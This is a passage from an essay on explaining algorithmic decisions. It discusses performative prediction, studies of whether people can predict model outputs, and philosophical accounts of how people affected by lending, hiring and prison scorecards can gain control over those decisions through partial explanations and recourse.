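The large figures count a person even if only one model out of two million gives that person a different decision. The last row is more useful to someone who has an explanation of the old model. If the prison service replaced one of the 78 scorecards with another at random, an exact explanation of the old one would still correctly predict 91% of the new decisions on average. The decisions that differ are mostly about people close to the threshold, who also have the most reason to consult an explanation.

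Models may agree less in other settings. Singh and Castillo required every scorecard to treat groups similarly and never to raise a prisoner's risk score for progress in rehabilitation, and they suggest that these restrictions may have excluded models that would have disagreed more. They also propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any model in the pool assigns. This settles disagreements in the prisoner's favour, but a complete explanation would then have to include all 78 scorecards.

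### When the explanation changes the data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions performative when they influence the outcome they forecast. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge her more interest, which makes default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) adds that customers may change their payment patterns in response to a model, which weakens the correlations the model learned from older records. A published explanation makes it easier for customers to adapt because it shows them what to change.

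Suppose a low credit card balance is good evidence that someone will repay, as long as nobody knows that it counts. The data justify 30 points for it, and the lender publishes that number. Some applicants now clear their cards just before they apply, so a low balance means less. If every published point removes half a point's worth of evidence, the next model awards

*w*(new) = 30 − 0.5 × *w*(old).

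The points go from 30 to 15, then to 22.5, 18.75 and 20.6, and settle at 20. When the lender publishes 20 points, the resulting data justify 20 points again, and retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. In symbols, a model *θ** is stable if

*θ** = arg min over *θ* of E[*ℓ*(*Z*; *θ*)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(*θ**).

Here *D*(*θ**) is the data that arise while *θ** is in use, and *ℓ* is the loss, which measures how wrong a model is on a case *Z*. A stable model is the best one for the data its own use produces. An explanation of such a model stays true no matter how often the lender retrains, as long as nothing else changes.

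Retraining does not always reach a stable point. If each published point removed a full point's worth of evidence, the sequence would be 30, 0, 30, 0, and each brochure would be wrong as soon as the next model arrived. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges quickly to a single stable point if the loss function is well behaved and the data shift little enough when the model changes. They also simulated lending, using the records of 18,357 people who could adjust three of their ten features. Retraining settled within a few rounds when people responded weakly but did not settle when they responded strongly.

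*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that retraining can settle even under strong feedback if part of the outcome does not depend on the model and training includes a penalty that shrinks the predictions. In the example that never settled, a penalty that halves each new value gives 30, 0, 15, 7.5 and 11.25, and eventually 10. The penalty makes the model less accurate, since the lender then awards 10 points when the data justify 20. Hardt also shows how to avoid this loss of accuracy in simple cases. The lender could use two rounds of retraining to work out the strength of the feedback, calculate that 15 points would be stable without a penalty, and publish that number. The calculation fails if people's responses change over time.

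A stable model can still perform badly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which the only stable model has the highest loss of any model, when each is judged on the data that results from using it. The model with the lowest loss may not be stable, so a lender that wanted to keep it would have to stop retraining.

### Versions, notice and frozen rules

A lender could manage explanations as companies manage software, by numbering each version of the model, announcing changes in advance and keeping the rule fixed for a stated period. Version numbers don't make the model less accurate. An applicant can use them to find out which explanation applied to a past decision, but not which one will apply next year. Advance notice helps her plan, but it delays updates to the model. If the lender announces every new model three months ahead, the model in use is always at least three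 months behind the data.

Freezing the rule gives the strongest assurance that an explanation will stay true. If the lender also freezes the threshold, an exact explanation stays exact for the whole period. A surrogate can still lose fidelity as the applicants change, so the lender should keep measuring its fidelity on recent cases and correct the brochure when necessary. Correcting the brochure does not affect the accuracy of the decisions.

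Freezing a model loses more accuracy when the world changes quickly. *Predicting Auction Price of Vehicle License Plate with Deep Recurrent Neural Network* (2017) compared retraining schedules for a model of auction prices. Yearly retraining gave an error 8.6% lower than no retraining, and monthly retraining reduced it by a further 3.3%. A one-year freeze therefore kept about three quarters of the benefit of monthly updates. In Ozechi's fraud study, retrained detectors scored 6.4% to 9.5% higher than the frozen one on F1, a measure lowered by both missed fraud and false alarms. But the retrained detectors also deteriorated. The frozen detector's score fell from 0.27 to 0.20, so retraining would have prevented only part of the decline.

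The Catalan prison service has used the risk tool RisCanvi since 2009, and it often lacks up-to-date training data. On people released in 2019, its balanced accuracy was 55%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Singh and Castillo's new scorecards reached about 70%. The scorecards were trained on roughly ten times as much data, with newly constructed labels, so RisCanvi's age alone does not explain the gap.

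A lender can also make a more modest promise that stays true for longer. The points in Singh and Castillo's 78 scorecards vary widely, but in all of them progress in rehabilitation can never raise a prisoner's risk score. That statement stays true if any of these scorecards replaces another, while a full account of the points does not. The scorecards were nearly as accurate as an ensemble of trees under the same restriction (70.0% against 70.7%), although this comparison does not measure how much the restriction itself reduces accuracy. A lender that retrained its model every month under a similar rule could promise that settling an overdue bill will never count against an applicant, but not that settling it will be enough to get her the loan, because an update may change how much more she needs to qualify.

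## How well people predict models: the experiments

An explanation can be short, accurate and up to date and still not help an applicant predict a model's decision. Researchers measure whether explanations help with simulatability tests, in which participants study a model's past outputs, with or without explanations, and then predict its outputs for new cases. The researchers compare the accuracy of participants who saw explanations with that of participants who did not, or compare the same participants' accuracy before and after seeing them.

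*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes two versions of the test. In forward simulation, a participant predicts the model's output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, the participant sees what the model did with one input and predicts what it will do with a changed version of it.

A badly designed test can make an explanation look better than it is. If participants see the explanation of the case they have to forecast, it may reveal the model's output. They can also score well by guessing the truth instead of the model's output. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) used a neural network that classified 83% of people's incomes correctly, so anyone who knew the real incomes could have forecast 83% of its outputs without learning anything about it. They therefore chose cases so that the network was correct on only half of them.

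### Formulas and explanation software

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports a series of experiments with 3,800 laypeople. In the first, 998 people forecast a model's price predictions for New York apartments, and another 252 estimated the prices without a model. The model was a weighted sum of either two inputs, floor area and number of bathrooms, or eight. About half the participants in each model group saw the weights, and the rest saw only the model's predictions. Both versions gave the same rounded predictions for typical apartments, so only the presentation differed.

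People who saw the two weights made the smallest errors. The test statistics imply that a typical member of this group forecast better than about 80% of the other participants. People who saw all eight weights made the largest errors, and a typical member did worse than about 70% of the others. Although they had the exact formula, they forecast its results less accurately than people who had seen only examples of its output. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American average, gave the same results. Participants received a flat $2.50 whatever they answered, so they had little reason to work through eight multiplications, whereas an applicant with a loan at stake might take more trouble.

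Seeing the weights also made people worse at correcting the model's mistake. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see the weights gave estimates closer to the inflated price than those who could not. In a later experiment, this difference essentially disappeared when a note pointed out the odd layout, which suggests that the weights had distracted people from it.

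Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation for complex models. They collected 2,166 predictions in 39 sessions with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Two methods clearly improved accuracy in some tests. LIME, which fits a small linear model to the complex model's behaviour around one case, raised accuracy on income records by 11 percentage points from an average of 71%. Showing participants the most similar known example raised accuracy in counterfactual tests by 10 points from an average of 63%. Both estimates have a margin of error of about 9 points. Lists of edits that would reverse the output, the Anchors method, and a combination of all four methods had no clear effect.

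The paper makes twenty such comparisons, and chance alone would typically make one of them look significant. But the margins of error are wide enough to hide useful effects. Some students also had trouble remembering what they had learned when they made their forecasts. That would be a bigger problem for an applicant who reads a brochure months before she applies.

More recent studies ask people to predict the behavior of language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 volunteers guess how GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, would answer yes/no questions. The volunteers saw its answer to a related question, with or without its own explanation of that answer. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 14 more correct guesses in 700. An explanation helped when it stated a rule that GPT-4 also applied to the new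 question. Explanations sometimes misled volunteers, who relied on a persuasive detail that did not affect the model's answer.

Human participants are slow and expensive, so many researchers now use language models in their place. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), for example, trains a second model to forecast the first and uses the second model's success to estimate how useful an explanation would be to people. The substitution is risky. In the study by Hong and Roth, explanations raised forecasting accuracy by about 15 and 31 points on average for two language models, but only 2 points for people. On the questions both answered, human and model forecasts agreed only about 60% of the time. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) adds that a language model can make forecasts without using the explanation, in which case its accuracy is weak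 evidence of what a human reader would learn.

### Complex algorithms that people can predict

In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence that people can predict a computationally complex system. They theorize that people can predict an algorithm, whatever its size, if and only if it is available, compact and aligned. An algorithm is available if the idea behind its behaviour comes easily to mind in that setting. It is compact if people can grasp its behaviour as a single idea, however much computation lies behind it. It is aligned if people who apply that idea get the same results as the algorithm.

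To test the theory, the researchers recruited 1,250 people in the United States and gave each a feed of political posts from Twitter/X. One of 25 algorithms had ranked each feed, and participants weren't told how it worked. They studied at least six posts ranked near the top and six ranked near the bottom. Next they saw ten pairs of new posts, predicted which post in each pair the algorithm would rank higher, and learned whether they were right. The test consisted of 30 more pairs without feedback, where random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

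| Conditions met | What the feeds ranked by |
|---|---|
| All three | Likes; newest first; severe toxicity; factual presentation; writing quality |
| Available and aligned | A ratio of likes, retweets and views; writing quality, reversed for less-liked posts; likes against retweets, reversed according to toxicity; a complicated mix of engagement, factual presentation and toxicity |
| Compact and aligned | First-person pronouns; odd digits in the engagement counts; commas as a share of punctuation; references to time |
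| Available and compact | Caring; achievement (both scored by a model that made many errors); likes with random noise; factual presentation with random noise |
| Aligned only | A mix of grammatical features; pronouns or commas, depending on likes |
| Available only | A mix of conservative values; the ratio of likes, retweets and views with random noise |
| Compact only | First-person pronouns with random noise; a vaguely specified link to winter |
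| None | The mix of grammatical features with random noise; caring plus commas |

Participants were right 85% of the time on average for the five algorithms that met all three conditions, and 54% of the time for the other twenty. Even the hardest of the five had higher accuracy (79.6%) than the easiest of the twenty (61.6%). Meeting only one or two conditions had no detectable benefit.

Computational complexity did not explain these differences. Participants predicted the feeds ranked by toxicity and writing quality well, even though a deep neural network scored the posts for toxicity and the language model GPT-4o rated their writing quality. They did little better than guessing on the feed that ranked posts by their share of commas, which is simple to compute. Measures of an explanation's length in bits leave out what the reader already knows. "Toxic posts come first" is a four-word explanation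 of a large network, and it works because readers already have a detailed idea of what toxic posts are like.

Participants often made good forecasts without identifying the rule. Only 133 of the 1,250 described it completely or almost completely, and 125 of those had one of the five predictable feeds. Someone who thought that the likes feed ranked posts by replies would have made exactly the same forecasts as someone who knew the rule, because posts with many likes also had many replies. Two people with the pronoun feed were almost always right because they ranked posts that were 15 to 17 days old lower. Their rule happened to fit the posts in the experiment and would probably fail on others. Forecast accuracy averaged 97.5% among people whose description was entirely correct and 55% among those whose description was entirely wrong.

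Accuracy was high partly because the test was easy. Every pair had one post from the top eighth of the ranking and one from the bottom eighth, which would be true of only about 3% of randomly drawn pairs (2 × 1/8 × 1/8). The equivalent in lending would be telling the safest applicants from the riskiest, which is much easier than predicting decisions near the approval threshold.

The theory is also partly true by definition, because people who have the right idea and apply it as the algorithm does will predict the algorithm correctly. The experiment adds evidence that people can find such an idea within minutes, and that researchers can tell which algorithms allow it. But Popowski and colleagues classified the algorithms by their own judgement, and they acknowledge that no sharp line separates compact algorithms from non-compact ones. In an earlier version of the study, participants predicted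 a supposedly non-compact feed, ranked by likes divided by views, better than the theory implied. The researchers found that other visible features of the posts could explain this, and left that feed out of the final experiment.

The final experiment covered one session, one topic and fixed algorithms. None of the feeds were personalised, and few were of a kind that real platforms use. The researchers recommend testing the theory in areas such as hiring and insurance. They did not test whether explaining the rule helps people predict a feed. The commas feed was hard to predict because few people think of commas, and a one-sentence explanation would probably fix that. Such an explanation is less likely to help applicants predict a lender's network that combines thirty unrelated facts. They could predict it only if those facts added up to one familiar idea, such as reliability in paying bills,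 and if their own judgments of reliability were close to the network's outputs.

### Forecasting an output and changing it

People can learn to influence a model without getting better at predicting its output. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) showed this with 173 online workers and models that classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. Participants first guessed how a model would classify a review. They then edited the review to lower the model's confidence in its classification, and could see that confidence change as they edited. They saw explanations only in practice rounds, after each guess.

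The table shows the results for BERT, a neural network that processes text. The last two columns cover the test rounds, when participants no longer had explanations.

| Explanation in practice rounds | Correct forecasts | Average fall in confidence (points) | Verdicts reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 9.2 | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 | 13.6% |
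| Word weights from a surrogate | 60.5% | 14.9 | 21.3% |
| The same weights plus 40 cue words | 55.7% | 23.6 | 31.6% |

The surrogate was a linear model that agreed with BERT on 88.2% of a large set of other reviews. The cue words were the 20 that the surrogate associated most strongly with each verdict. Participants who had this list forecast verdicts no better than those who had no explanation, but they reduced the model's confidence and reversed its verdicts more than twice as much. They could influence a verdict with a few words that reliably push the model in one direction, but to forecast it they would have had to know how all the words in a review add up.

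Each group had only about 25 people, and the live display of the model's confidence gave them an advantage that loan applicants rarely have. The control group had the same display, so it does not explain the benefit of the cue words.

*Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) tested whether people could use an explanation to get a desired outcome and whether they could generalise from it. Counterfactual explanations helped people get the outcome but made them significantly worse at generalising, perhaps because they drew attention to the few features a person could change. Transparent explanations, which describe the mechanism as a whole, helped with both. SHAP explanations made people feel able to change the outcome but did not significantly improve their ability to do so.

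### Feeling informed

People's sense of understanding is a poor guide to either ability. With explanations, the volunteers who predicted GPT-4 were only 2 points more accurate, but their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate how well each explanation showed the model's reasons, and found no evidence that higher ratings went with more accurate predictions.

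Psychologists use the term "illusion of explanatory depth" for people's tendency to think they understand complex systems better than they do. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues looked for this illusion among non-technical users of local explanations. According to the survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), participants consistently rated their own understanding lower once they had to apply it.

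People can become falsely confident when an explanation leaves something out. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), participants had a good understanding of what the explanations they found easiest stated, but a poor understanding of what those explanations left unspecified. For example, an applicant who reads that a lender considers income and missed payments may understand the sentence but wrongly assume that nothing else counts.

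The main studies measured different combinations of three separate outcomes: whether people could predict a model's output, whether they knew if an input raised or lowered it, and whether they felt informed.

| Study | Forecasting an output | Knowing how to push it | Feeling informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes, as confidence |
| Hase and Bansal | Yes | Only the effect of changes chosen for them | Yes, as ratings of explanations |
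| Arora and colleagues | Yes | Yes, by editing | No |
| *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* | Yes, as generalising | Yes | Yes |
| Hong and Roth | Yes | Only the effect of changes chosen for them | Yes, as confidence |
| Popowski and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes, as confidence |

Most of these participants had nothing at stake in the model's decisions. For *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023) interviewed 30 people, including some whom such systems affect, about an algorithm that Austria's public employment agency had planned to use on job-seekers. Each participant received a global explanation built around a flowchart and presented as text, in conversation or in interactive form. Afterwards, participants could discuss whether the algorithm was fair, though the detail and reasoning they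 gave varied with how well they understood it. The study examined understanding through what participants said and did not score any of the three outcomes in the table.

The Austrian algorithm also shows that people may need to know more than which way an input pushes a result. It would have sorted job-seekers by their predicted chances of finding work, and attributes such as gender and nationality could lower the prediction. The agency planned to give less support to people with high chances and regular support to those with medium chances, and to refer those with low chances to another facility. Even a job-seeker who knew exactly how each attribute affected her score could not have told which result to hope for without knowing how the agency would use it.

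## The argument that partial understanding is enough for control

In the hotel-review experiment, workers with a list of cue words reversed far more of a classifier's verdicts than workers without one, even though they were no better at predicting them. The argument for algorithmic control, which generalises from cases like this, is that people can often influence a decision with much less knowledge than they would need to predict every decision a model makes. In the legal debate, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) makes a related proposal to view explanations as a way to help people act, and to choose what each one includes based on the action it should support.

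### The premises

The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. People need to be able to shape decisions that weigh heavily on their lives, such as whether they get a job or a loan.
2. To shape such a decision deliberately, a person needs to know which changes to her situation would change it, or would change her chances.
3. She can know this without knowing how the model works inside, and without being able to predict its output in every case.
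4. Therefore, she can shape the decision without a global explanation of the model.

Vaassen's paper contains all three premises, although it does not use the term "algorithmic control" and calls for more transparency. He thinks that many systems fail even the modest standard in premise 2, and he notes that researchers rarely mention it. A review of more than 100 texts on explainable AI listed 28 things that people want from it, and none was the ability of affected people to influence outcomes.

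The word "deliberately" matters in premise 2 because someone may pay off a debt for other reasons and get a loan by luck. Vaassen connects this to responsibility, arguing that we can hold a person responsible for an outcome only if what she intends is reliably connected to what happens, and that this connection weakens when she doesn't know what counts toward the decision.

Premise 3 is the most contested. Chung and colleagues maintain that only the full model and its weights can describe the complete mechanism of a deep neural network. If they are right, applicants will never have that mechanism in a form they can understand, and control has to rest on partial understanding. But premise 3 establishes only that a person could have the right partial knowledge, not that anyone can supply it for a particular model.

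The conclusion also applies only to control. Vaassen allows that people may still have to examine how a system works internally to judge whether it is reliable and fair.

### Causes without mechanisms

Vaassen calls an AI system opaque to a person to the extent that she is not in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes. Opacity therefore comes in degrees, and the same system can be more opaque to an applicant than to the engineer who built it.

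His test for a cause comes from philosopher James Woodward's "interventionist" theory. One thing causally explains another if changing the first, while leaving other causes alone, goes with a change in the second or in its probability. Suppose an applicant with weak references is rejected for a job. If the same application with better references would have had a higher chance, the weak references help explain the rejection. This is true however the system stores the importance of references, even if its code never mentions them.

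To grasp such an explanation, a person must know the cause and understand how the outcome changes with it. Vaassen compares this to a volume switch. Anyone can understand that the sound gets louder as the switch moves, without knowing the mechanism. Since the test is about what would happen if the cause changed, it works equally well for decisions not yet made.

Vaassen's main example is GOV-1, an imaginary algorithm that decides every application for a government job from a questionnaire. It selects better candidates than any human team or rival algorithm. People trust it, the government takes responsibility for its mistakes, and applicants can demand to be assessed by a system without AI. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers. A student who wants to work for the government cannot tell whether to aim for high grades or an international exchange, or whether she was wrong to give up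 her student union role for an extra maths credit. She also cannot sensibly weigh this career against starting a family or learning the sitar.

The example shows that an algorithm can leave people without control even when the usual complaints about algorithms don't apply. GOV-1 is accurate and accountable, but the student still cannot plan. A list of the competences that improve her chances would be enough to answer her question, even if she still had no idea who would get the job.

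In choosing patterns for such a list, Vaassen recommends looking for correlations that are robust across the situations in which people will use the algorithm. He imagines that a Twitter handle without numerals raises the chances of white women with foreign law degrees by 0.02% and affects no one else. This pattern is too fragile to interest most people. He also imagines that applicants without a university degree succeed only if they score above 150 on an IQ test and can show that they firmly refuse to believe conspiracy theories. In that case, nearly everyone needs a degree, which future applicants should know.

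He argues that these robust patterns are easier to obtain than full algorithmic transparency, which requires understanding the mathematics inside the system. A tester can find them using only the system's inputs and outputs. The same is true of human decisions. A hiring committee may systematically mark down candidates with foreign-sounding names without any member intending it, and an outsider can discover this by comparing applications, even if the committee could not have reported it.

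### What a lender would have to say

Two other accounts give similar reasons for informing people but differ on what a lender should say. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, starts from an interest in "informed self-advocacy", which includes the ability to represent one's interests when institutions make rules, to plan one's life under the existing rules, and to hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. One of her examples is IMPACT, a complex, proprietary model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers. Teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why, and colleagues who wanted to keep their own jobs would not have known what to change.

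Vredenburgh thinks that to plan, people need to know the relevant rules and what generally causes the outcome the rules reward, which in lending is usually repayment. Vaassen's account instead concerns what causes the model's decision. The five-item scorecard awards ten points for an account at least five years old, but keeping an old account open probably doesn't make anyone more able to repay. An applicant who knew only what helps people repay might therefore close it. Vredenburgh thinks people need to know the rules too because a decision process may favour one way of achieving the outcome over another. For example, a credit scorer might reward a low ratio of loan to debt and ignore the ratio of debt to income.

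Vredenburgh asks only for a high-level description of the rules. The philosopher Kathleen Creel calls this "functional transparency", meaning knowledge of how inputs relate to outputs, rather than of how the code produces a result or what happened in a particular run. Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to such descriptions, which *No right to an explanation* disputes in most cases. She adds that people should have free experts to help them use what they learn. When Indiana automated its welfare decisions, applicants received denials for "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which signature or document was missing.

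Rubel and colleagues base their account on practical agency, which in its fuller form means acting to carry out one's plans or realise one's values. They argue that a person has a claim to information about a decision system when the system has restricted her ability to act, it significantly affects her life, and the information would let her correct or reduce those effects. The claim is stronger if the system is presented as judging people on things they are responsible for, and also if it makes errors, but other considerations can outweigh it. They also recognise a claim to correct false data.

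One of their cases shows what happens without this information. In 2015 Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail to move into her apartment after an accident left him unable to speak, walk or care for himself. Screening software reported a disqualifying criminal record but gave no date, charge or outcome. Mikhail had no convictions, yet the manager refused him. Neither the manager nor Arroyo knew what the record contained, so she had nothing specific to contest. Rubel and colleagues think she had a claim to understand the refusal even if she could do nothing about it, but that claim is about more than control.

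The table applies the three accounts to the scorecard.

| Account | What the applicant should be able to do | What the lender might say beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Vaassen | Influence the decision | "Bringing your debt below 40% of your income raises your score, whatever your income and job." |
| Vredenburgh | Plan, challenge mistakes and comment on the rules | "We lend to people who are likely to repay. We consider income, payments, debt, job and account, for these reasons. A free adviser can help you." |
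| Rubel and colleagues | Correct or reduce harmful effects | "A credit agency supplies your payment record. It sometimes confuses people with similar names. This is how to check and correct yours." |

None of these statements includes the points or the threshold, so an applicant could not use them to forecast decisions. They are also not interchangeable, because someone whose record contains another person's missed payment gains 30 points by correcting it, but might never think to if the lender told her only that lower debt helps.

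### Lowering a debt

The scorecard also shows that a person can change a decision with only partial knowledge of how it is made. An applicant has a good income, a steady job and one old account, but she has missed a payment and her debt exceeds 40% of her income. She scores 20 + 15 + 10 = 45, and the lender, whose threshold is 65, refuses her. It tells her only that lower debt helps. She pays off part of the debt from her wages until it falls below 40%, which adds 25 points. She gets the loan with a score of 70, still without knowing the threshold or how many points any item is worth.

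Now suppose she uses the money in her old account to pay the debt, then closes the account. She gains 25 points and loses 10, which leaves her with 60, and the lender refuses her again.

| | Keeps the old account | Closes the old account |
|---|---|---|
| Debt stays high | 45, refused | 35, refused |
| Debt falls below 40% | 70, approved | 60, refused |

The lender's statement was true in both cases, since low debt is worth 25 points whether or not she has an old account. The second plan failed because it also changed something the lender had not mentioned.

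Partial knowledge supports control when an input's effect keeps its direction across the person's realistic options. More precisely, let *A* be the set of ways in which she could realistically lower her debt, and let *a(x)* be her file after she has taken option *a*. Knowing that lower debt helps is a safe guide for her if

*f(a(x))* > *f(x)* for every *a* in *A*.

Each option counts as a whole, including its side effects. Both of her plans meet the condition, because 70 and 60 are higher than 45. But the condition guarantees only that she moves towards approval. Whether she is approved depends on the size of the effect and on the threshold.

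The lender refuses 14 of the 16 types of applicant with high debt. If they lower their debt and change nothing else, six of the 14 get the loan, and the other eight move closer to the threshold but stay below it. Of the seven with an old account, four get the loan if they lower their debt and keep the account, but only two do if they lower their debt and close it. An applicant who knows only that lower debt helps can therefore reduce hers without hurting her chances, but she needs to know more to predict whether she will get the loan.

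The condition fails at the earlier lender whose model adds 0.75*x*² − *x* for existing credit. If an applicant with €10,000 of credit pays off €2,000, her score falls. It rises above its starting value only if she pays off more than two thirds of the credit, about €6,667. The advice "less credit helps" therefore works for an applicant who can clear the whole sum but misleads one who can spare only €2,000. The lender can correct it by adding that paying off more than two thirds helps and paying off less does not, which is still far from a full description of the model.

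The same true statement about a model can give one person control and mislead another. Vaassen's robust patterns hold across the situations where an algorithm will be used, but an applicant needs a pattern that holds across her own options, which differ from person to person. Vaassen points out that some people can get a better-paid job more easily than they can move to another postcode. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024) adds that doubling a down payment is out of reach for most borrowers but "a phone call away for some".

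### What a simplified explanation leaves out

A common objection to explaining complex models from the outside is that the explanations omit details of the process, and the omitted details may be the ones that mattered. Vaassen attributes this objection to the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whose 2019 paper *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* calls for interpretable models instead. In the worst case, an explanation presents a correlation as a cause. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) reports a related criticism, that such methods only rationalise decisions after the fact.

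The case of the applicant who closed her account supports the objection, because "lower debt helps" left out the item that lost her the loan. Experts who took part in *The explanation dialogues* (2025) had a similar worry about a global SHAP plot for credit decisions. One suspected that the plot was misleading because moving money from savings to a checking account would not improve a customer's chances. This was only a hunch, but applicants would act on that kind of information.

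Vaassen replies that every explanation leaves out an enormous number of things that contributed to an event. If the risk of omitting something important were enough to reject a method, people would have to give up explanations of everything else too. He thinks researchers should judge a method by whether it reliably gives correct explanations where people use it, and must investigate this case by case.

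Cardiff University's article develops the reply by comparing these methods with idealisation in science. The ideal gas law ignores the size of molecules and the attraction between them, yet scientists use it to explain how gases behave. Engineers can use Newtonian physics, which later research has superseded, to explain why a bridge will collapse under a certain load. These explanations fail only when the omitted details affect which intervention would work. Where molecular attraction is crucial, for example, the gas law might wrongly imply that cooling a gas would have prevented an explosion.

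The comparison shows that an explanation can simplify without being false, but not that any particular method is good enough. Physicists know that the gas law becomes unreliable at high pressures and low temperatures because they have measured gases under those conditions. An applicant with a simplified account of a lender's network usually has no similar tests to show where the account fails. Some methods also do badly by Vaassen's own standard, as SHAP did when Bilodeau and colleagues tested it on small changes to an input. The reply is more convincing when someone has run the model itself on a changed file, because the result then comes from the model rather than an approximation.

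Vredenburgh considers the same objection and concedes that simplified accounts of some very complex systems may be too inaccurate to help people, and may even give them an illusion of understanding. When an institution makes high-stakes decisions about harms or entitlements, she would still rule out opaque procedures that give people no opportunity to understand how to conform to the rules. When it distributes benefits, more abstract explanations can suffice, as long as they leave the people competing for them equally well placed. She doesn't demand an interpretable model everywhere, but a lender or agency making those high-stakes decisions might have no acceptable alternative.

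### Finding out whether a pattern holds

"Lower debt never hurts" is a claim about every applicant, so verifying it may seem to require the global knowledge that complex models rarely allow. Proving that it holds without exception can be very hard. Suppose a neural network approves everyone except people who have low debt and meet some complicated logical condition on their other features. Lowering debt then hurts someone if any combination of those features meets the condition. Deciding whether such a combination exists is NP-complete, because networks can encode any logical formula.

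Testing becomes much easier if a few exceptions are acceptable. Tubella and colleagues (2019) proposed putting a "glass box" around an AI system by checking its inputs and outputs for violations of moral norms. Vaassen suggests a simpler version that would report how differences in the inputs correlate with differences in the outputs, so that existing software for discovering causes could analyse the data.

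Past decisions alone can mislead, however, because people with low debt often have higher incomes too. To avoid this, a lender can copy real applicants' files, lower only the debt, and run both versions through the model. If the score falls for none of 3,000 randomly chosen applicants, then by the earlier formula for clean test records, at most about one in a thousand applicants would be an exception. The lender needs the same number of tests whether the model has five inputs or five hundred.

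A complex model may have no short and accurate description and still respond to debt in the same direction for almost everyone. Very many different rules share that property, and a tester can check for it without finding out which of them the lender uses. This makes the direction more accessible than a global explanation, even though both can be tested on a random sample.

The test can miss exceptions concentrated in a small group. If only 60 of the 3,000 applicants belong to that group, the score could still fall for up to about 5% of its members despite a clean result. The test also misses side effects unless the tester includes them. Files in which only the debt changes would not have revealed the danger of closing an old account, so the tester needs to find out how people actually pay off their debts.

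The lender can often check every realistic option for one person. If a model has 30 yes/no inputs and an applicant can change only five of them, she has 32 possible files, including her present one. The lender can run all 32 and tell her which would succeed. The answer is certain if the model and the rest of her file stay the same, and neither of them needs to know the model's results for anyone else. This is less useful to a student planning a career, because her file will have changed in many other ways by the time she applies, so she has to rely on patterns that hold for people in general.

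Either way, the applicant depends on someone else's tests. Pamuk observes in *Beyond Transparency* that a person told what change would reverse a decision has to take this on authority. That person can choose whether to act on the information but cannot scrutinise it.

An independent auditor with access to the model could repeat the tests. Vaassen doubts that auditing helps much with control, because audits can support complaints and accusations of bias without giving affected people anything to act on. Vredenburgh has a similar worry about evidence without explanation. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was turned down for all of them. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest score, on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Vredenburgh thinks most people in Behm's position, without a lawyer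 in the family, would not have known what the score meant or that they could challenge it.

These are good objections to audits that report only whether a system passed. They are weaker when the auditor publishes the directions and known exceptions in words applicants can use. Vredenburgh's free experts could also help, because they see many people's cases and can notice patterns that no single applicant could.

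An Australian example suggests that general information of this kind can work. The government used an algorithm to detect welfare overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly across fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when she had no income and was therefore entitled to benefits. Vredenburgh reports that once public campaigns had explained the general method, people could correct mistaken debts without a detailed account of their own case. But the method was simple, and people could check it against their own income records. Applicants to a lender that uses a neural network would usually need an auditor to check for them.

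A lender can also build the direction into the model, as Singh and Castillo did when they required that progress in rehabilitation never raise a prisoner's risk score. The lender then knows the direction by design and does not have to estimate it from a sample. An auditor would still have to confirm that the restriction is in place and stays there after each update, and the lender would still have to warn applicants about side effects such as closing an old account.

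## Acting on partial knowledge: recourse, settings and joint action

People who cannot predict a model's decisions can still influence them. An applicant can find out which change would reverse a refusal, or adjust her file before she applies. Social media users can use their feed's settings. People whose data a model learns from can act together to change that data.

### The nearest file that would have succeeded

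Recourse is a change a person can feasibly make to turn an unfavourable automated decision into a favourable one. It usually starts from a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. In an example from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that she would have got the loan with £45,000. She doesn't need to know anything else about the model, because the lender works out what would have changed the decision.

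The lender's program keeps the model *f* fixed and looks for a file *x′* that produces the desired output *y′* while staying as close as possible to the applicant's own file *x*:

arg min over *x′*, max over *λ*, of *λ*(*f(x′)* − *y′*)² + *d(x, x′)*.

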